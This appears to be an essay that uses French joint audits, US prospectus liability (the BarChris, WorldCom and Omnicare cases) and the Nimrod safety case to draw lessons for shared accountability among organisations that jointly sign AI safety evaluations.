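Accountants have been signing jointly for far longer than AI evaluators have. In a joint audit, two independent firms examine the same company's accounts and sign one opinion on them. France is the best-known country to require this. *La nomination d'un commissaire aux comptes* (2021), a leaflet from the accounting firm Eurex, explains that any French company or other body that must publish consolidated accounts (the combined figures of a parent company and the companies it controls) has to appoint two auditors.

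Revue Banque, a French banking magazine, traces joint audits to a law of 1867, when a company's auditors were amateurs with a role much like that of the committee of owners in an apartment block. Legislators later limited the rule to companies that raised money from the public, and then to groups with consolidated accounts. The magazine was sceptical of the rule's value. It recalled that in the late 1980s the stock market regulator allowed both auditors to come from the same firm and remarked that the second was often there only for show.

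### How two firms reach one opinion

The professional standard NEP 100 governs joint audits in France. According to the text reproduced on the legal website French Business Law, the two firms together form the company's statutory audit body and must jointly examine how the company prepared its accounts, with each able to challenge the other.

Each firm must itself learn how the company works, assess the risk that its accounts as a whole are seriously wrong, and decide how large an error would matter, according to H3C's *Avis 2012-01* (2012). H3C was the French audit regulator until the Haute autorité de l'audit (H2A) replaced it in 2024. The firms then divide the remaining checks in a balanced way, based on the amount of work and each team's experience and qualifications. *NEP-100. Audit des comptes réalisé par plusieurs commissaires aux comptes*, as published by the national auditors' institute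 (CNCC), requires them to exchange some of these tasks regularly during their appointment, which normally lasts six years, and to reconsider the risks together as evidence comes in. Exchanging tasks means that one firm may catch an error the other has missed.

Each firm then reviews the other's work. H2A's *Vademecum Commission des sanctions* (2026), a digest of disciplinary decisions, sets out what this cross-review involves. The reviewer must judge whether the other firm's tests were sufficient, though it does not have to repeat them, and must do extra work if the results are unconvincing. It must finish before the firms deliver their report and record in its own file what it looked at and why it was satisfied. Neither firm can withhold its files from the other on grounds of professional secrecy, and a reviewer cannot excuse a thin review by saying that its partner refused access. Two AI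 evaluators that wanted to sign one conclusion would need a similar right to see each other's logs, but their separate confidentiality agreements with the developer might well forbid this.

The firms must also be independent of each other. They breach the code of ethics if the same person owns shares in both, even indirectly, and the regulator does not need to show that the link affected anyone's judgement. All of these duties also apply when a company chooses a joint audit voluntarily.

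The two firms issue a single report, normally with a single conclusion. If they cannot agree, the report gives each firm's conclusion and its reasons, according to guidance from H3C (2022). Investors can then see that the auditors disagree and why. A firm with doubts can also state its own conclusion instead of accepting its partner's, so it cannot easily say later that its partner outvoted it.

### Who pays when the accounts are false

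French law gives people who relied on a false audit opinion a wider right to sue than they would have under *Caparo* or *Ultramares*. Under the Commercial Code, auditors are liable to third parties as well as to the company for harm caused by their faults and negligence. Investors do not have to show that the auditors had them in mind. Proving that the fault caused their loss is often harder, because an investor who had seen accurate accounts might have bought the shares anyway. French courts can deal with this by compensating investors only for the lost chance of making a better decision.

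Each firm that signs a joint audit opinion is liable for its own faults, not for everything the other did wrong, but a careless review of the other's work is itself a fault. Suppose one firm checks a foreign subsidiary and accepts a skilfully forged bank letter. The other firm reviews the file, finds the letter and has no reason to doubt it. Only the first firm could be at fault, if it should have written to the bank directly. If the file contained no bank letter, the second firm should have noticed, and both would be at fault. French courts can then hold the firms liable much as under joint and several liability, and divide the damages between them according to how serious each firm's fault was.

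In disciplinary cases, the regulator examines each firm and each partner who signed, so a single false opinion can produce very different penalties.

### The William Saurin accounts

The best-documented example concerns Agripole, the parent of a food group that included the canned-meal maker William Saurin. The group had about 2,500 employees and annual sales of around €800 million. Its founder and sole shareholder, Monique Piffaut, died on November 30, 2016, and just afterwards the managers told the auditors about frauds of nearly €240 million in the group's customer accounts and its advance payments for supplies. The auditors had certified the accounts without reservation for years. The main companies entered insolvency proceedings within months.

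Mazars, a large international firm, had audited Agripole since 2007. From 2009 to 2014 its joint auditor was Michel Tamet & Associés, a firm from Saint-Étienne. In a February 2021 decision, *Dossier n° FR 2019-09 S*, the disciplinary panel of the regulator H3C called this joint audit a pure façade. Under the engagement letter, the Tamet firm had only to review Mazars's work, not carry out checks of its own. From 2010 Michel Tamet no longer did that review. In his activity returns he declared one hour a year for the audits of 2012, 2013 and 2014. The panel found that he had done nothing on those accounts except some seriously deficient work on deferred tax.

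Mazars did carry out audits, but the panel found serious faults in them. The group had recorded large advances on stocks of beef. For four years the two Mazars partners who signed, Pierre Sardet and Eric Schwaller, accepted Piffaut's spoken explanations of these advances without looking at the contracts or invoices. They also accepted sales revenue based on price increases that customers had not agreed to. Sardet relied on Schwaller's oral summaries of the work and did not know the members of his own audit team. While he was certifying the accounts of Piffaut's companies, he also advised her on how to pass on her fortune.

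Two firms from the PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) network audited other companies in the group jointly with Mazars, and one of them replaced the Tamet firm at Agripole for 2015. Sardet told investigators that he had had no contact with Laurent Gravier, the PwC partner who signed alongside him. The panel found Gravier seriously negligent over the beef advances too, but it counted far fewer breaches against him and treated gaps in his record of the cross-review as less serious.

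| Firm | Role | Penalty for the firm | Penalty for partners who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazars | Joint auditor of Agripole and auditor of many subsidiaries | 12-month suspended ban and €400,000 | Sardet: struck off, €100,000 and a three-year management ban. Schwaller: 18-month suspended ban and €50,000 |
| Michel Tamet & Associés | Joint auditor of Agripole until 2014 | Five-year suspended ban | Tamet: struck off |
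| PwC Audit | Joint auditor of Agripole for 2015 and of three subsidiaries | Reprimand and €50,000 | Gravier: reprimand and €10,000 |
| PwC Entreprises | Joint auditor of three subsidiaries in earlier years | Reprimand | Gravier, as above |

Mazars and Schwaller appealed, according to *Société Mazars et autre* (2021), a preliminary ruling by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The table therefore shows the penalties the regulator imposed, which may not be the final ones.

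The fines are a poor guide to how the panel divided the blame. The panel could fine auditors only for breaches after June 17, 2016, when a European reform took effect, so the Tamet firm paid nothing, although the panel considered its conduct particularly serious. The panel suspended the firm's ban because enforcing it would have led to the firm's liquidation and put its staff out of work. The fines totaled €610,000, about a quarter of one percent of the amount of the fraud.

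Tamet could not defend himself by saying that Mazars had done the audit, because the panel regarded signing without doing the work as the offence. It also held Sardet's slight involvement against him. Mazars could not blame its co-auditor for failing to catch its mistakes, since it had helped to set up and maintain a joint audit in which nobody would check its work. Mazars also had a failing that it could not attribute to a co-auditor. The regulator had warned it every year from 2010 to 2016 that it had no proper system for identifying risky clients of this kind and depended on its partners to report them.

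A more recent case depended partly on the cross-review. In February 2026, H2A's disciplinary commission sanctioned two firms that had audited a bank. It fined RSM Paris €800,000 with a two-year suspended ban, and Saint Honoré BK&A €250,000 with a one-year suspended ban (H2A press release, *La Commission des sanctions de la Haute autorité de l'audit sanctionne deux*, 2026). H2A concludes from the decision that if the file contains no record of the cross-review on the day the auditors sign, the law treats the review as never having happened. The regulator therefore doesn't have to argue about what the partners may have discussed without recording it. The rule also encourages firms to fill in forms, but the commission has held in another case that questionnaires are inadequate if they do not show what the other firm tested or any critical analysis of it.

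### Three other ways to divide the work

Under India's standard on joint audits, SA 299, each firm has much less responsibility for its partner's work. In the version that took effect in 2018, when joint auditors divide the work, each is responsible only for its own share. They are jointly and severally responsible for work they did not divide, for decisions they took together about the audit plan, and for how the accounts present and disclose information. A joint auditor may assume that the others have done their share properly and need not review it. The firms record the division in a signed document and give it to those who govern the company, but an investor who sees only the joint report may not know which firm checked what. A firm that disagrees with the others can issue its own report.

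Making each firm responsible only for its own part of the audit is fairer to a firm that did its part well, and it is cheaper because nobody pays for a cross-review. But it removes the main reason for an outsider to trust two signatures more than one, since only one firm may have checked each part of the accounts carefully.

The international standard ISA 600 covers a different arrangement, in which one firm signs the opinion on a group and other firms examine some of its subsidiaries. As lead signatory, the group auditor must direct, supervise and review their work and take responsibility for the whole opinion. Its report must not mention the other firms unless a law requires it, and must then make clear that the mention does not reduce the group auditor's responsibility. If the group auditor cannot get adequate evidence about an important subsidiary, it must find that evidence another way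 or qualify its opinion.

American auditors can also take responsibility for the whole audit. AS 1206, a standard from the US audit regulator, lets a lead auditor divide that responsibility with another firm instead, but firms seldom do so. The standard took effect for financial years ending from mid-December 2024. A lead auditor that divides responsibility must state in its report that it relies on another firm for part of the group and how large that part is, for example as a percentage of assets and revenue. The company also files the other firm's report. The lead auditor must still satisfy itself that the other firm is independent and qualified, and it remains responsible for combining the figures correctly.

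Suppose firm A and firm B both work on a group's accounts, and a false figure appears in the accounts of a subsidiary that only B examined. The four rules would have these results.

| Rule | Does A answer for the false figure? | What readers learn about the division |
|---|---|---|
| France, NEP 100 | Yes, if its review of B's work was careless | Usually only that both firms signed |
| India, SA 299 | Generally not, if the firms had allotted that work to B | Usually only that both firms signed |
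| International, ISA 600 | Yes, as group auditor | Usually nothing about B |
| United States, AS 1206 | Not for B's part, if the report divides responsibility | That another firm examined part of the group, and how large a part |

These rules govern professional duties, not damages, but judges often look to them when deciding what a careful auditor would have done. If a report openly divides responsibility, it is also harder for a reader to claim that they relied on A for B's part.

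### The gap between BCCI's auditors

Dividing an audit can be dangerous if no firm answers for the whole, even when each firm knows what it has to examine. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had a holding company and a bank in Luxembourg, and another bank in the Cayman Islands. Until 1987, Ernst & Whinney audited the two Luxembourg companies and Price Waterhouse audited the Cayman bank. This was a split audit, in which each firm signed for different companies, rather than a French-style joint audit.

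The bank's managers ran these companies as one business and could move loans and losses between them. An auditor in Luxembourg would see a payment to the Cayman bank as a transaction with a sister company whose books another reputable firm was checking, and the auditor in the Cayman Islands would see the other side of the transaction. Each could find the records it checked in order, even though neither followed the money from beginning to end. Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown concluded in *The BCCI Affair* (1992), a report to the US Senate, that using two auditors, neither with the right to examine the whole group, had helped the bank hide its frauds in its early years.

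The split explains only part of what happened. Price Waterhouse became the sole auditor in 1987, but regulators did not close the bank until July 1991, after the firm had reported extensive fraud to the Bank of England. Managers who falsify records and disguise borrowers under other people's names can deceive even an auditor who sees the whole group. Having a single auditor keeps managers from hiding fraud by dividing information between two firms, but that auditor must still ask the right questions.

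The Cayman bank's liquidators later sued Ernst & Whinney, which had not audited that bank, as well as the bank's own auditor. In *Bank of Credit and Commerce International (Overseas) Ltd v Price Waterhouse (No 2)* (1998), the English Court of Appeal allowed the claim against Ernst & Whinney to proceed because the two banks' businesses were so closely connected that the firm arguably owed the Cayman bank a duty. The court did not decide that the firm was liable. Even so, a firm that limits its work to one part of a closely connected system cannot be certain that its responsibility stops there.

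### Whether a second signature makes an audit better

Supporters of joint audits mainly argue that two firms may notice more than one firm would, and that a company that wants a false opinion has to persuade both. The economists Mingcherng Deng, Tong Lu, Dan Simunic and Minlei Ye challenged both arguments in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (2014). Their mathematical model compares an audit by one large firm with joint audits by two large firms or by a large and a small one. In the model, the evidence can become less precise when a large firm works with a small one, because each has a reason to save effort and benefit from the other's work.

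For example, suppose an extra check would cost €60,000 and reduce the expected damages from a faulty audit by €100,000. A sole auditor would do the check and be €40,000 better off. Two firms that shared the damages equally would each save only €50,000, so neither would pay for the check alone. They could agree to split the cost, but each would then have to trust the other to work carefully, because care is hard to observe.

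Under joint and several liability, a large firm whose partner has little money knows that it may have to pay almost everything, so it keeps most of its incentive to be careful. The small firm can lose no more than it owns, so it has less reason to work hard or to challenge its partner. Deng and colleagues also argued that a company could exploit the difference between the firms by seeking the more favourable opinion within the pair. Tamet's one hour a year fits the theory well, but Mazars performed badly too, and a single scandal cannot show how often joint auditors free-ride.

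Researchers rarely observe audit failures directly, so many of them study abnormal accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that neither its cash flows nor its ordinary circumstances explain. Large abnormal accruals can suggest that managers have manipulated the figures. Jere Francis, Chrystelle Richard and Ann Vanstraelen studied French listed companies in *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (2009). Companies whose two auditors included one of the four largest audit firms had fewer accruals that inflated profit than companies that used none of the four, and the difference was greater when both auditors were among the four. Every company in the sample had two auditors, so the study provides evidence about which firms to choose but not about whether two are better than one.

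Mikko Zerni and colleagues could make that comparison in Sweden, where some companies choose to have a joint audit. *Do Joint Audits Improve Audit Quality?* (2012) found that these companies reported profits more cautiously, had smaller abnormal accruals and received better credit ratings, but paid higher audit fees. Companies willing to pay for a second auditor may have been more careful already, and although the researchers tried to adjust for this, statistical adjustments cannot entirely rule it out.

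Denmark provides a better test because it changed the law for all listed companies at once. It had required them to have two auditors since 1930 and abolished the rule in 2005. Cédric Lesage, Nicole Ratzinger-Sakel and Jaana Kettunen compared joint and single audits around the change in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (2017). They found higher fees for joint audits but no significant difference in abnormal accruals. The test is imperfect because listed companies across the European Union had to adopt international accounting standards in the same year, which could have hidden a modest effect. Paul André and colleagues compared French companies with British and Italian ones in *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?* (2016) and also found higher fees in France without evidence of better quality.

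The studies disagree most about pairing large and small firms. In *The Effect of Joint Auditor Pair Composition on Audit Quality* (2017), Gerald Lobo and colleagues examined how French companies wrote down assets that had lost value. When performance suggested that a write-down was due, companies audited by two of the largest firms were less likely to make one than companies audited by a large and a smaller firm. The free-riding model would predict the opposite. Two large firms may have been more reluctant to challenge each other, or the companies that chose them may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

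The evidence that joint audits cost more is stronger than the evidence that they catch more errors. None of these studies measures how thoroughly the firms reviewed each other's files, which French regulators treat as the key to joint auditing. Similarly, a second AI evaluator might be worth its fee if it examined the first one's raw results, but just reading the draft report might add very little.

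### Britain's proposal for joint audits

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority recommended joint audits in April 2019, more because it feared what would happen if one of the four largest audit firms collapsed than because it wanted to catch errors. Those four firms audited about 97% of the 350 biggest companies on the London stock market. The authority wanted most of these companies to appoint two auditors, at least one of them from outside the big four. Smaller firms would gain experience of large clients, and because both auditors would be responsible for the opinion, each would have a reason to check the other's work. The large firms objected that joint audits would add cost and allow problems to be missed because neither auditor had covered them.

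The government preferred a weaker plan, which it published in 2021 and confirmed in 2022. Under a "managed shared audit", one firm would audit the group and sign the main opinion, while a smaller firm would audit a meaningful share of the subsidiaries. Smaller firms would have gained some of the experience the authority wanted for them, and one firm would have been clearly responsible for the group accounts. But the smaller firm would have had no duty to question the group auditor's work, so the plan lacked the mutual checking that might have justified a second firm's fee. That government left office in 2024 without putting either plan into law.

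## Signing a United States securities prospectus

The two firms in a French joint audit do the same kind of work, so a regulator can hold both to the same standard. When an American company sells shares or bonds to the public, its directors, the banks that sell the securities and the accountants who audited its figures all vouch for it, though they do very different jobs. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes them all answer to investors for the same document, but what each must prove to escape liability depends on their role.

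The document is the registration statement, which the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Its main part is the prospectus, which goes to investors.

### Who is liable, and for which parts

An investor can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect, or left out a material fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if it would matter to a sensible investor's decision. The investor does not need the special relationship that a claim for negligent misstatement requires, and usually need not have read the document. According to the law firm Bracewell's *Section 11 in Review* (2024), the investor also does not have to prove dishonesty, which the main American rule on securities fraud does require.

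*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, GovInfo's official text of section 11, lists who can be sued: the company issuing the securities (the issuer), everyone who signed the registration statement, every director, and every underwriter, usually a bank that buys the securities from the company and resells them. An expert, such as an accountant or engineer, is liable only if it agreed to be named, and only for the part it prepared or certified.

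The issuer is liable for a material falsehood however careful it was. Everyone else has a due diligence defence if they can prove they took reasonable care, meaning the care a prudent person would take in managing their own property.

| Defendant | Part of the document | What the defendant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | All of it | No due diligence defence |
| Expert | The part it certified | It investigated reasonably, and believed on reasonable grounds that the part was true |
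| Directors, other signatories and underwriters | Parts that no expert certified | They investigated reasonably, and believed on reasonable grounds that those parts were true |
| Directors, other signatories and underwriters | Parts that another expert certified | They did not believe those parts were false and had no reasonable ground to |

Under the rule in the last row, each bank and director can rely on an expert's work without investigating it, as long as they have no reason to doubt it. They therefore don't have to repeat the audit.

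Two other defences would be useful to AI evaluators. An expert escapes liability if it proves that the registration statement did not fairly represent its report. A signatory who loses confidence in the document before it takes effect can avoid liability by resigning and telling the SEC and the company in writing that they will not be responsible for it. An AI evaluation contract could similarly let the evaluator withdraw its name and publish the fact. But a disclaimer like the one that protected the bank in *Hedley Byrne* would not work under the Securities Act, which voids any term that requires investors to waive their rights under it.

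### How much each defendant pays

Suppose a company sells $200 million of bonds and investors lose $80 million because the registration statement was false. Section 11 defendants are generally jointly and severally liable for the whole loss. They can claim contribution from each other, but a defendant guilty of fraud cannot claim it from one who was not.

The law limits this rule in several ways. An underwriter normally pays no more than the total price of the securities it sold to the public, so a bank that sold a tenth of these bonds would pay at most $20 million. The bank loses this protection if it knowingly took a special benefit from the issuer that the other underwriters did not share in proportion. Any defendant can also reduce the damages by proving that something other than the false statements it is liable for caused part of the fall in value. An auditor need not pay for a fall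 caused by false statements in parts it did not certify.

Since 1995, outside directors, who sit on the board but do not work for the company, have generally been liable only for their own share of the fault unless they knew of the falsehood. A director with 5% of the fault would owe $4 million of the $80 million. If other defendants could not pay, the director might owe up to 50% more, for a total of $6 million. However, outside directors are jointly and severally liable for whatever the others cannot pay to investors who had a net worth below $200,000 and lost more than a tenth of it.

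### The directors and bankers of a bowling company

In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corporation* (1968), Judge Edward McLean of the federal trial court in Manhattan found no earlier decision directly on these defences. BarChris built bowling alleys. Its sales had risen from about $800,000 in 1956 to about $8.5 million in 1960, but it constantly needed cash because it had to pay for construction long before it received most of the price. In May 1961 it sold bonds that investors could convert into shares. The company entered bankruptcy proceedings the next year, and more than 60 investors sued.

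The prospectus put the company's unfilled orders at $6.9 million, when the true figure was $2.4 million. It reported nearly twice the actual gross profit for the first quarter of 1961. It also did not reveal that many customers had fallen behind on their payments or that BarChris would use about $1 million of the new money to pay old debts. McLean did not count the error in earnings for 1960, which the prospectus gave as 75 cents a share instead of 65. He thought investors would not have cared, since even the lower figure was almost double that of the year before.

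Several defendants argued that they could rely on more of the document without checking it, because the lawyers who had prepared it were experts too and so experts had vouched for every page. McLean held that the only expert was the accounting firm Peat, Marwick, which had certified only the audited figures up to the end of 1960. The most serious errors concerned 1961. He then considered each defendant in turn.

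The company's founders had little education and may never have read the prospectus, but McLean held that a director who signs is liable whether or not they read or understood the document. In any case, the founders knew that BarChris was short of cash, since they had lent it money. The treasurer, Kircher, claimed that he had answered every question truthfully and that the lawyers and accountants should have asked better ones. McLean found that Kircher had withheld information, but added that he would have been liable even if he had answered honestly. He knew facts that contradicted the prospectus, so he could not rely even on the audited figures. An AI developer's safety chief who knew of a dangerous test result would be in the same position if the outside evaluators never asked about it.

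The controller, Trilling, was a minor figure who was not a director. He had done what his superiors asked and assumed that others would get the rest right. McLean said this would have been enough if he had not signed.

Auslander, the chairman of a local bank, had joined the board only a month before the bond sale. He signed a loose signature page, glanced at an earlier draft and accepted the officers' word that everything was correct. His enquiries before joining had amounted to a general credit check. He could rely on Peat, Marwick for the 1960 figures, which he had no reason to doubt. Being new did not excuse him from checking the rest, because otherwise any company could protect its directors by appointing them at the last minute.

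The hardest case was Grant, a director and the company's outside lawyer, who had drafted much of the document. McLean believed that Grant was honest and that the officers had misled him. McLean did not expect a lawyer to audit his client, but he did expect Grant to check what he easily could. Grant had never read the company's financing agreements or asked to see the contracts behind the figure for unfilled orders.

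Eight banks underwrote the bonds. Seven made no investigation and relied on the eighth, Drexel, which left the checking to its lawyers. The lawyers asked sensible questions, and one insisted that the figure for orders must be "hard and fast", but nobody compared it with the contracts. A junior colleague spent a day at the company, and the only major contract he could remember seeing was an insurance policy. McLean reasoned that making banks liable would give investors no extra protection if the banks could just repeat what managers told them. He held Drexel responsible for its lawyers' failure, and held the other seven banks responsible because they had relied on Drexel and the lawyers.

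The other banks could not defend themselves by saying they had relied on Drexel, because a lead underwriter is not an expert under the statute. The same distinction would be useful in a joint AI assessment. An evaluator may reasonably accept a partner's results on biological weapons if the partner has openly certified them, but it should not assume that the partner has checked everything else just because the partner leads the project.

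Peat, Marwick could not rely on anyone else. Berardi, who did most of its audit, was about 30, had not yet qualified as a certified public accountant and knew nothing about the bowling business. He counted an alley called Heavenly Lanes as sold, not realising that it was the same alley as Capitol Lanes, which BarChris still owned and ran. In May 1961 he spent 20½ hours checking whether the company's position had changed since the audit. The position had become much worse, but he accepted the controller's reassurances and skipped steps in his firm's written programme.

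McLean judged Berardi by the accounting profession's own standards and still found his work inadequate. He called the question of Capitol Lanes "a rather close one", and the firm lost on it because it had to prove that its investigation was reasonable. In an ordinary negligence case, the investors would have had to prove carelessness, and the firm might have won on that point.

All the defendants therefore lost on at least part of the document, although several had honestly believed it. McLean postponed deciding how they should divide the damages and how much of the investors' loss came from the collapse of the bowling boom rather than from the prospectus.

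### When relying on the auditor is not enough

The telecommunications company WorldCom sold about $17 billion of bonds in May 2000 and May 2001. In April 2001, the month before the second sale, its managers began disguising part of what it paid to use other companies' networks as long-term investment, which made profits look larger. The first such entry was for $771 million. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002, and when it corrected its accounts, net assets of about $50 billion became a deficit of about $20 billion.

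The banks that had sold the bonds argued that the managers had deceived everyone, including the auditor, Arthur Andersen, and that section 11 allowed banks to rely on audited accounts. Judge Denise Cote (2004), in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, agreed that such reliance is normally reasonable but held that it "may not be blind". A bank loses the defence if it comes across a warning sign, or red flag, and does nothing about it. She defined a red flag broadly, as anything that would destroy a reasonable person's confidence that the certified figures were accurate, even if it does not suggest fraud or a bad audit.

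Anyone who compared published accounts could have seen a possible red flag: WorldCom reported spending a much smaller share of its revenue on network costs than its closest competitors did. The banks said this might simply show that WorldCom was efficient, but Cote left the question to a jury. An AI evaluator might face the same question if a model refused dangerous requests far more often in the developer's tests than any similar model did. The result could reflect excellent safeguards or a faulty test, and a signatory relying on it would need to find out which.

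A signatory who sees a warning sign must look into it but need not repeat the expert's work. Cote discussed an earlier case about the software company Toolworks, whose underwriters had found a memo suggesting that it had backdated a sales contract. They demanded an explanation from the auditor, obtained written confirmation of particular contracts and asked other accounting firms about the accounting method. An appeals court held that this was a reasonable investigation, but said that the underwriters could not have relied on the audit if they had done nothing.

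The WorldCom banks also relied on "comfort letters", in which Andersen reported on a limited review of the unaudited quarterly accounts. Cote held that such a letter does not turn those accounts into an expert's statement, because a review lacks most of the tests an audit requires. The banks therefore had to show that they had investigated the quarterly figures themselves. AI evaluators should be equally careful about what they count as certified, because a reviewer who has read a developer's test report and noticed nothing wrong has given something closer to a comfort letter than an audit opinion.

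The banks' best excuse was lack of time. Under rules from the early 1980s, a large company can register securities in advance, then choose a bank and sell them within hours. Cote acknowledged that several law professors doubted banks could still investigate seriously and wanted to relax the banks' liability. But the SEC had considered the problem and refused to give banks a safe harbour. It told them to study likely clients in advance and pointed out that nobody can force a bank to go ahead before it has finished checking. An evaluator with four days to test a model can likewise sign a narrower statement or refuse to sign, though refusing is harder for a small organisation that depends on a developer's goodwill.

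Citigroup, whose investment bank had jointly led both bond sales, had settled before the ruling for $2.575 billion. That settlement also covered claims that one of its analysts had knowingly misled investors. According to a later judgment reproduced by Casemine, the court "largely denied" the other banks' attempt to avoid a trial, and they settled in early 2005. J.P. Morgan alone paid $2 billion, and investors recovered more than $6 billion from all the defendants. Twelve former directors paid about $60 million, including some $25 million of their own money.

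Andersen, which had certified the false accounts and had largely collapsed after the Enron scandal, agreed in April 2005 to pay $65 million. The court approved a supplemental settlement with Andersen in December 2012, according to *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* by BLB&G, the investors' lawyers. The banks, which had relied on Andersen's audit, had paid far more. Settlements do not establish how much fault each party bore, and these probably depended as much on each party's ability to pay as on how careless it had been.

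### When an honest opinion misleads

Much of a safety assessment is opinion rather than facts such as sales figures. The US Supreme Court considered how section 11 applies to opinions in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug companies and others complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued.

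Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the court, held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A statement of opinion can be untrue if the speaker does not hold the opinion, or if the statement also contains a false factual claim. For example, if a company says it believes its televisions have the best picture because it uses a patented technology, but it does not use that technology, it has made a false statement.

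Omnicare's opinion could still mislead because of what it left out. A reasonable investor assumes that a company has some proper basis for a formal statement about its legal position. If the company had never consulted a lawyer, or its lawyers had advised the opposite, the statement would be misleading even if the managers sincerely believed it. But a company need not report every doubt. If one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior ones, investors would not usually expect to be told. An investor who sues must identify particular facts about what the company did or knew that make the opinion misleading to someone who reads it fairly and in context. Kagan warned that this would be difficult, and the court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply the test.

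Suppose a developer and two evaluators sign the sentence "we judge the risk to be low". If the model later causes a disaster, that alone does not make the sentence misleading under *Omnicare*. If one evaluator privately thought the risk was high, its statement was false when it signed. If the sentence continued "because the model failed every test of hacking skill", and the model had passed two of those tests, the signatories would have misstated a fact.

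A sincere judgement with a weak basis is a harder case. Readers would expect the signatories to have tested for the main risks on a model close to the released one. Readers would be misled if the evaluators had tested only an earlier version, or if most of the developer's own specialists had concluded that the risk was high. One tester's disagreement would probably not matter, unless that tester was the only person who had examined the dangerous capability.

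The word "we" is also a problem because it suggests that each organisation reached its own judgement. If the second evaluator only read the first one's summary, the sentence hides that, and the second evaluator could be sincere and still mislead readers. It could instead write, "We reviewed our partner's summary but did no tests, and saw no reason to disagree," which would be accurate but much less reassuring.

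*Omnicare* interprets the Securities Act, so it would not automatically govern a safety statement published on a website. California's AI transparency law, for example, excuses false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The *Omnicare* test is still a good guide for drafting, because the facts that keep an opinion from misleading are the ones a reader needs to decide how far to trust it.

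### What prospectus liability would lack in AI

Section 11 works partly because investors' losses are easy to measure. A court compares what the investor paid with what the security is now worth, and can never award more than the price at which the company offered it to the public. A court could measure the losses of investors in an AI developer's shares this way. The hospitals in the earlier example could probably show their lost income from their accounts, although they would have to separate it from losses with other causes. The patients' injuries have no market price, and although courts regularly value injuries, they must do so person by person. The price of the product would be a poor limit on damages, since a patient may have paid nothing for the model that caused the harm.

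AI evaluators also lack agreed rules on how long to test, which tests are enough and what "low risk" means, though they have some voluntary guidance. McLean could compare Berardi's work with generally accepted auditing standards, and he used accounting rules to help decide whether BarChris should have counted an alley as sold. A judge could still hold an AI evaluator to its own written test plan, as McLean did with Peat, Marwick. That would catch an evaluator that skipped steps in its plan but not one whose plan was poor, and it might tempt evaluators to promise less.

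The third missing element is a set of defendants who can pay. Banks and large audit firms have capital and buy insurance, and directors usually have insurance through their companies. The biggest AI developers could pay large claims, but a nonprofit with a few dozen staff could not pay even a share of a $100 million loss. The underwriters' cap would be hard to adapt because it relies on a bank's exposure growing with the amount of securities it sells. An evaluator that accepts no fee, like METR in the Hugging Face investigation, has no comparable stake on which to base a limit.

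Section 11 might, however, apply directly to AI evaluators if a developer sold shares to the public and its registration statement named an evaluator, with the evaluator's consent, as the author of a safety report used there. Investors could then argue that the evaluator was an expert. The statute covers anyone "whose profession gives authority to a statement", and a court would have to decide whether AI evaluation is such a profession. If it is, the evaluator would have the burden of proving that it had investigated carefully. An evaluator unwilling to take that risk should refuse consent before the registration statement takes effect.

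## The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The crew had depended on a faulty safety case, the structured argument that the aircraft was safe to fly. Three organisations had finished it about a year and a half earlier. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturer, had written most of it. A project team at the Ministry of Defence had commissioned it, completed the last part and accepted the whole. QinetiQ, a defence research company, had served as independent adviser and approved BAE's work.

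The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a London barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) less than two years later. In his executive summary (which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*), he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

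### A hot pipe beside the fuel

The fire began in a compartment next to a fuel tank, where a hot-air pipe ran close to fuel couplings. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the pipe ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling, though it might have leaked from a coupling. He could not be certain of its source because enemy forces near the crash site had cut the examination short and most of the wreckage later disappeared.

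The danger had built up over 20 years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original pipe in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and made in-flight refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. Both companies later became part of BAE, so BAE was looking for flaws in designs it had inherited. It knew the aircraft best, but it also had an interest in finding those designs sound.

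Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He saw a similar attitude at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* lists "success-engendered optimism" among the causes the two disasters shared.

A long record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a certain kind of fire. Dividing three by the number of hours, a common statistical rule, shows only that the true rate is probably below one fire in 100,000 hours. The Nimrod had also flown for about 20 years without permanent refuelling equipment, so part of its record came from what was effectively a different aircraft. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it cited a chatbot's good record after connecting the model to new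 tools.

### From the list of hazards to the signatures

Work on the Nimrod safety case began in 2001, and regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost of the Nimrod safety case at £400,000. In the first two phases, BAE had to identify the aircraft's hazards, judge how serious and likely each was, and record the evidence that it was under control. In the third phase, the project team dealt with the remaining risks.

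Haddon-Cave found that BAE planned its phases of the safety case badly and rushed them. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning without a risk rating. Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air pipe. For many of the open or unclassified hazards, BAE only vaguely recommended further work.

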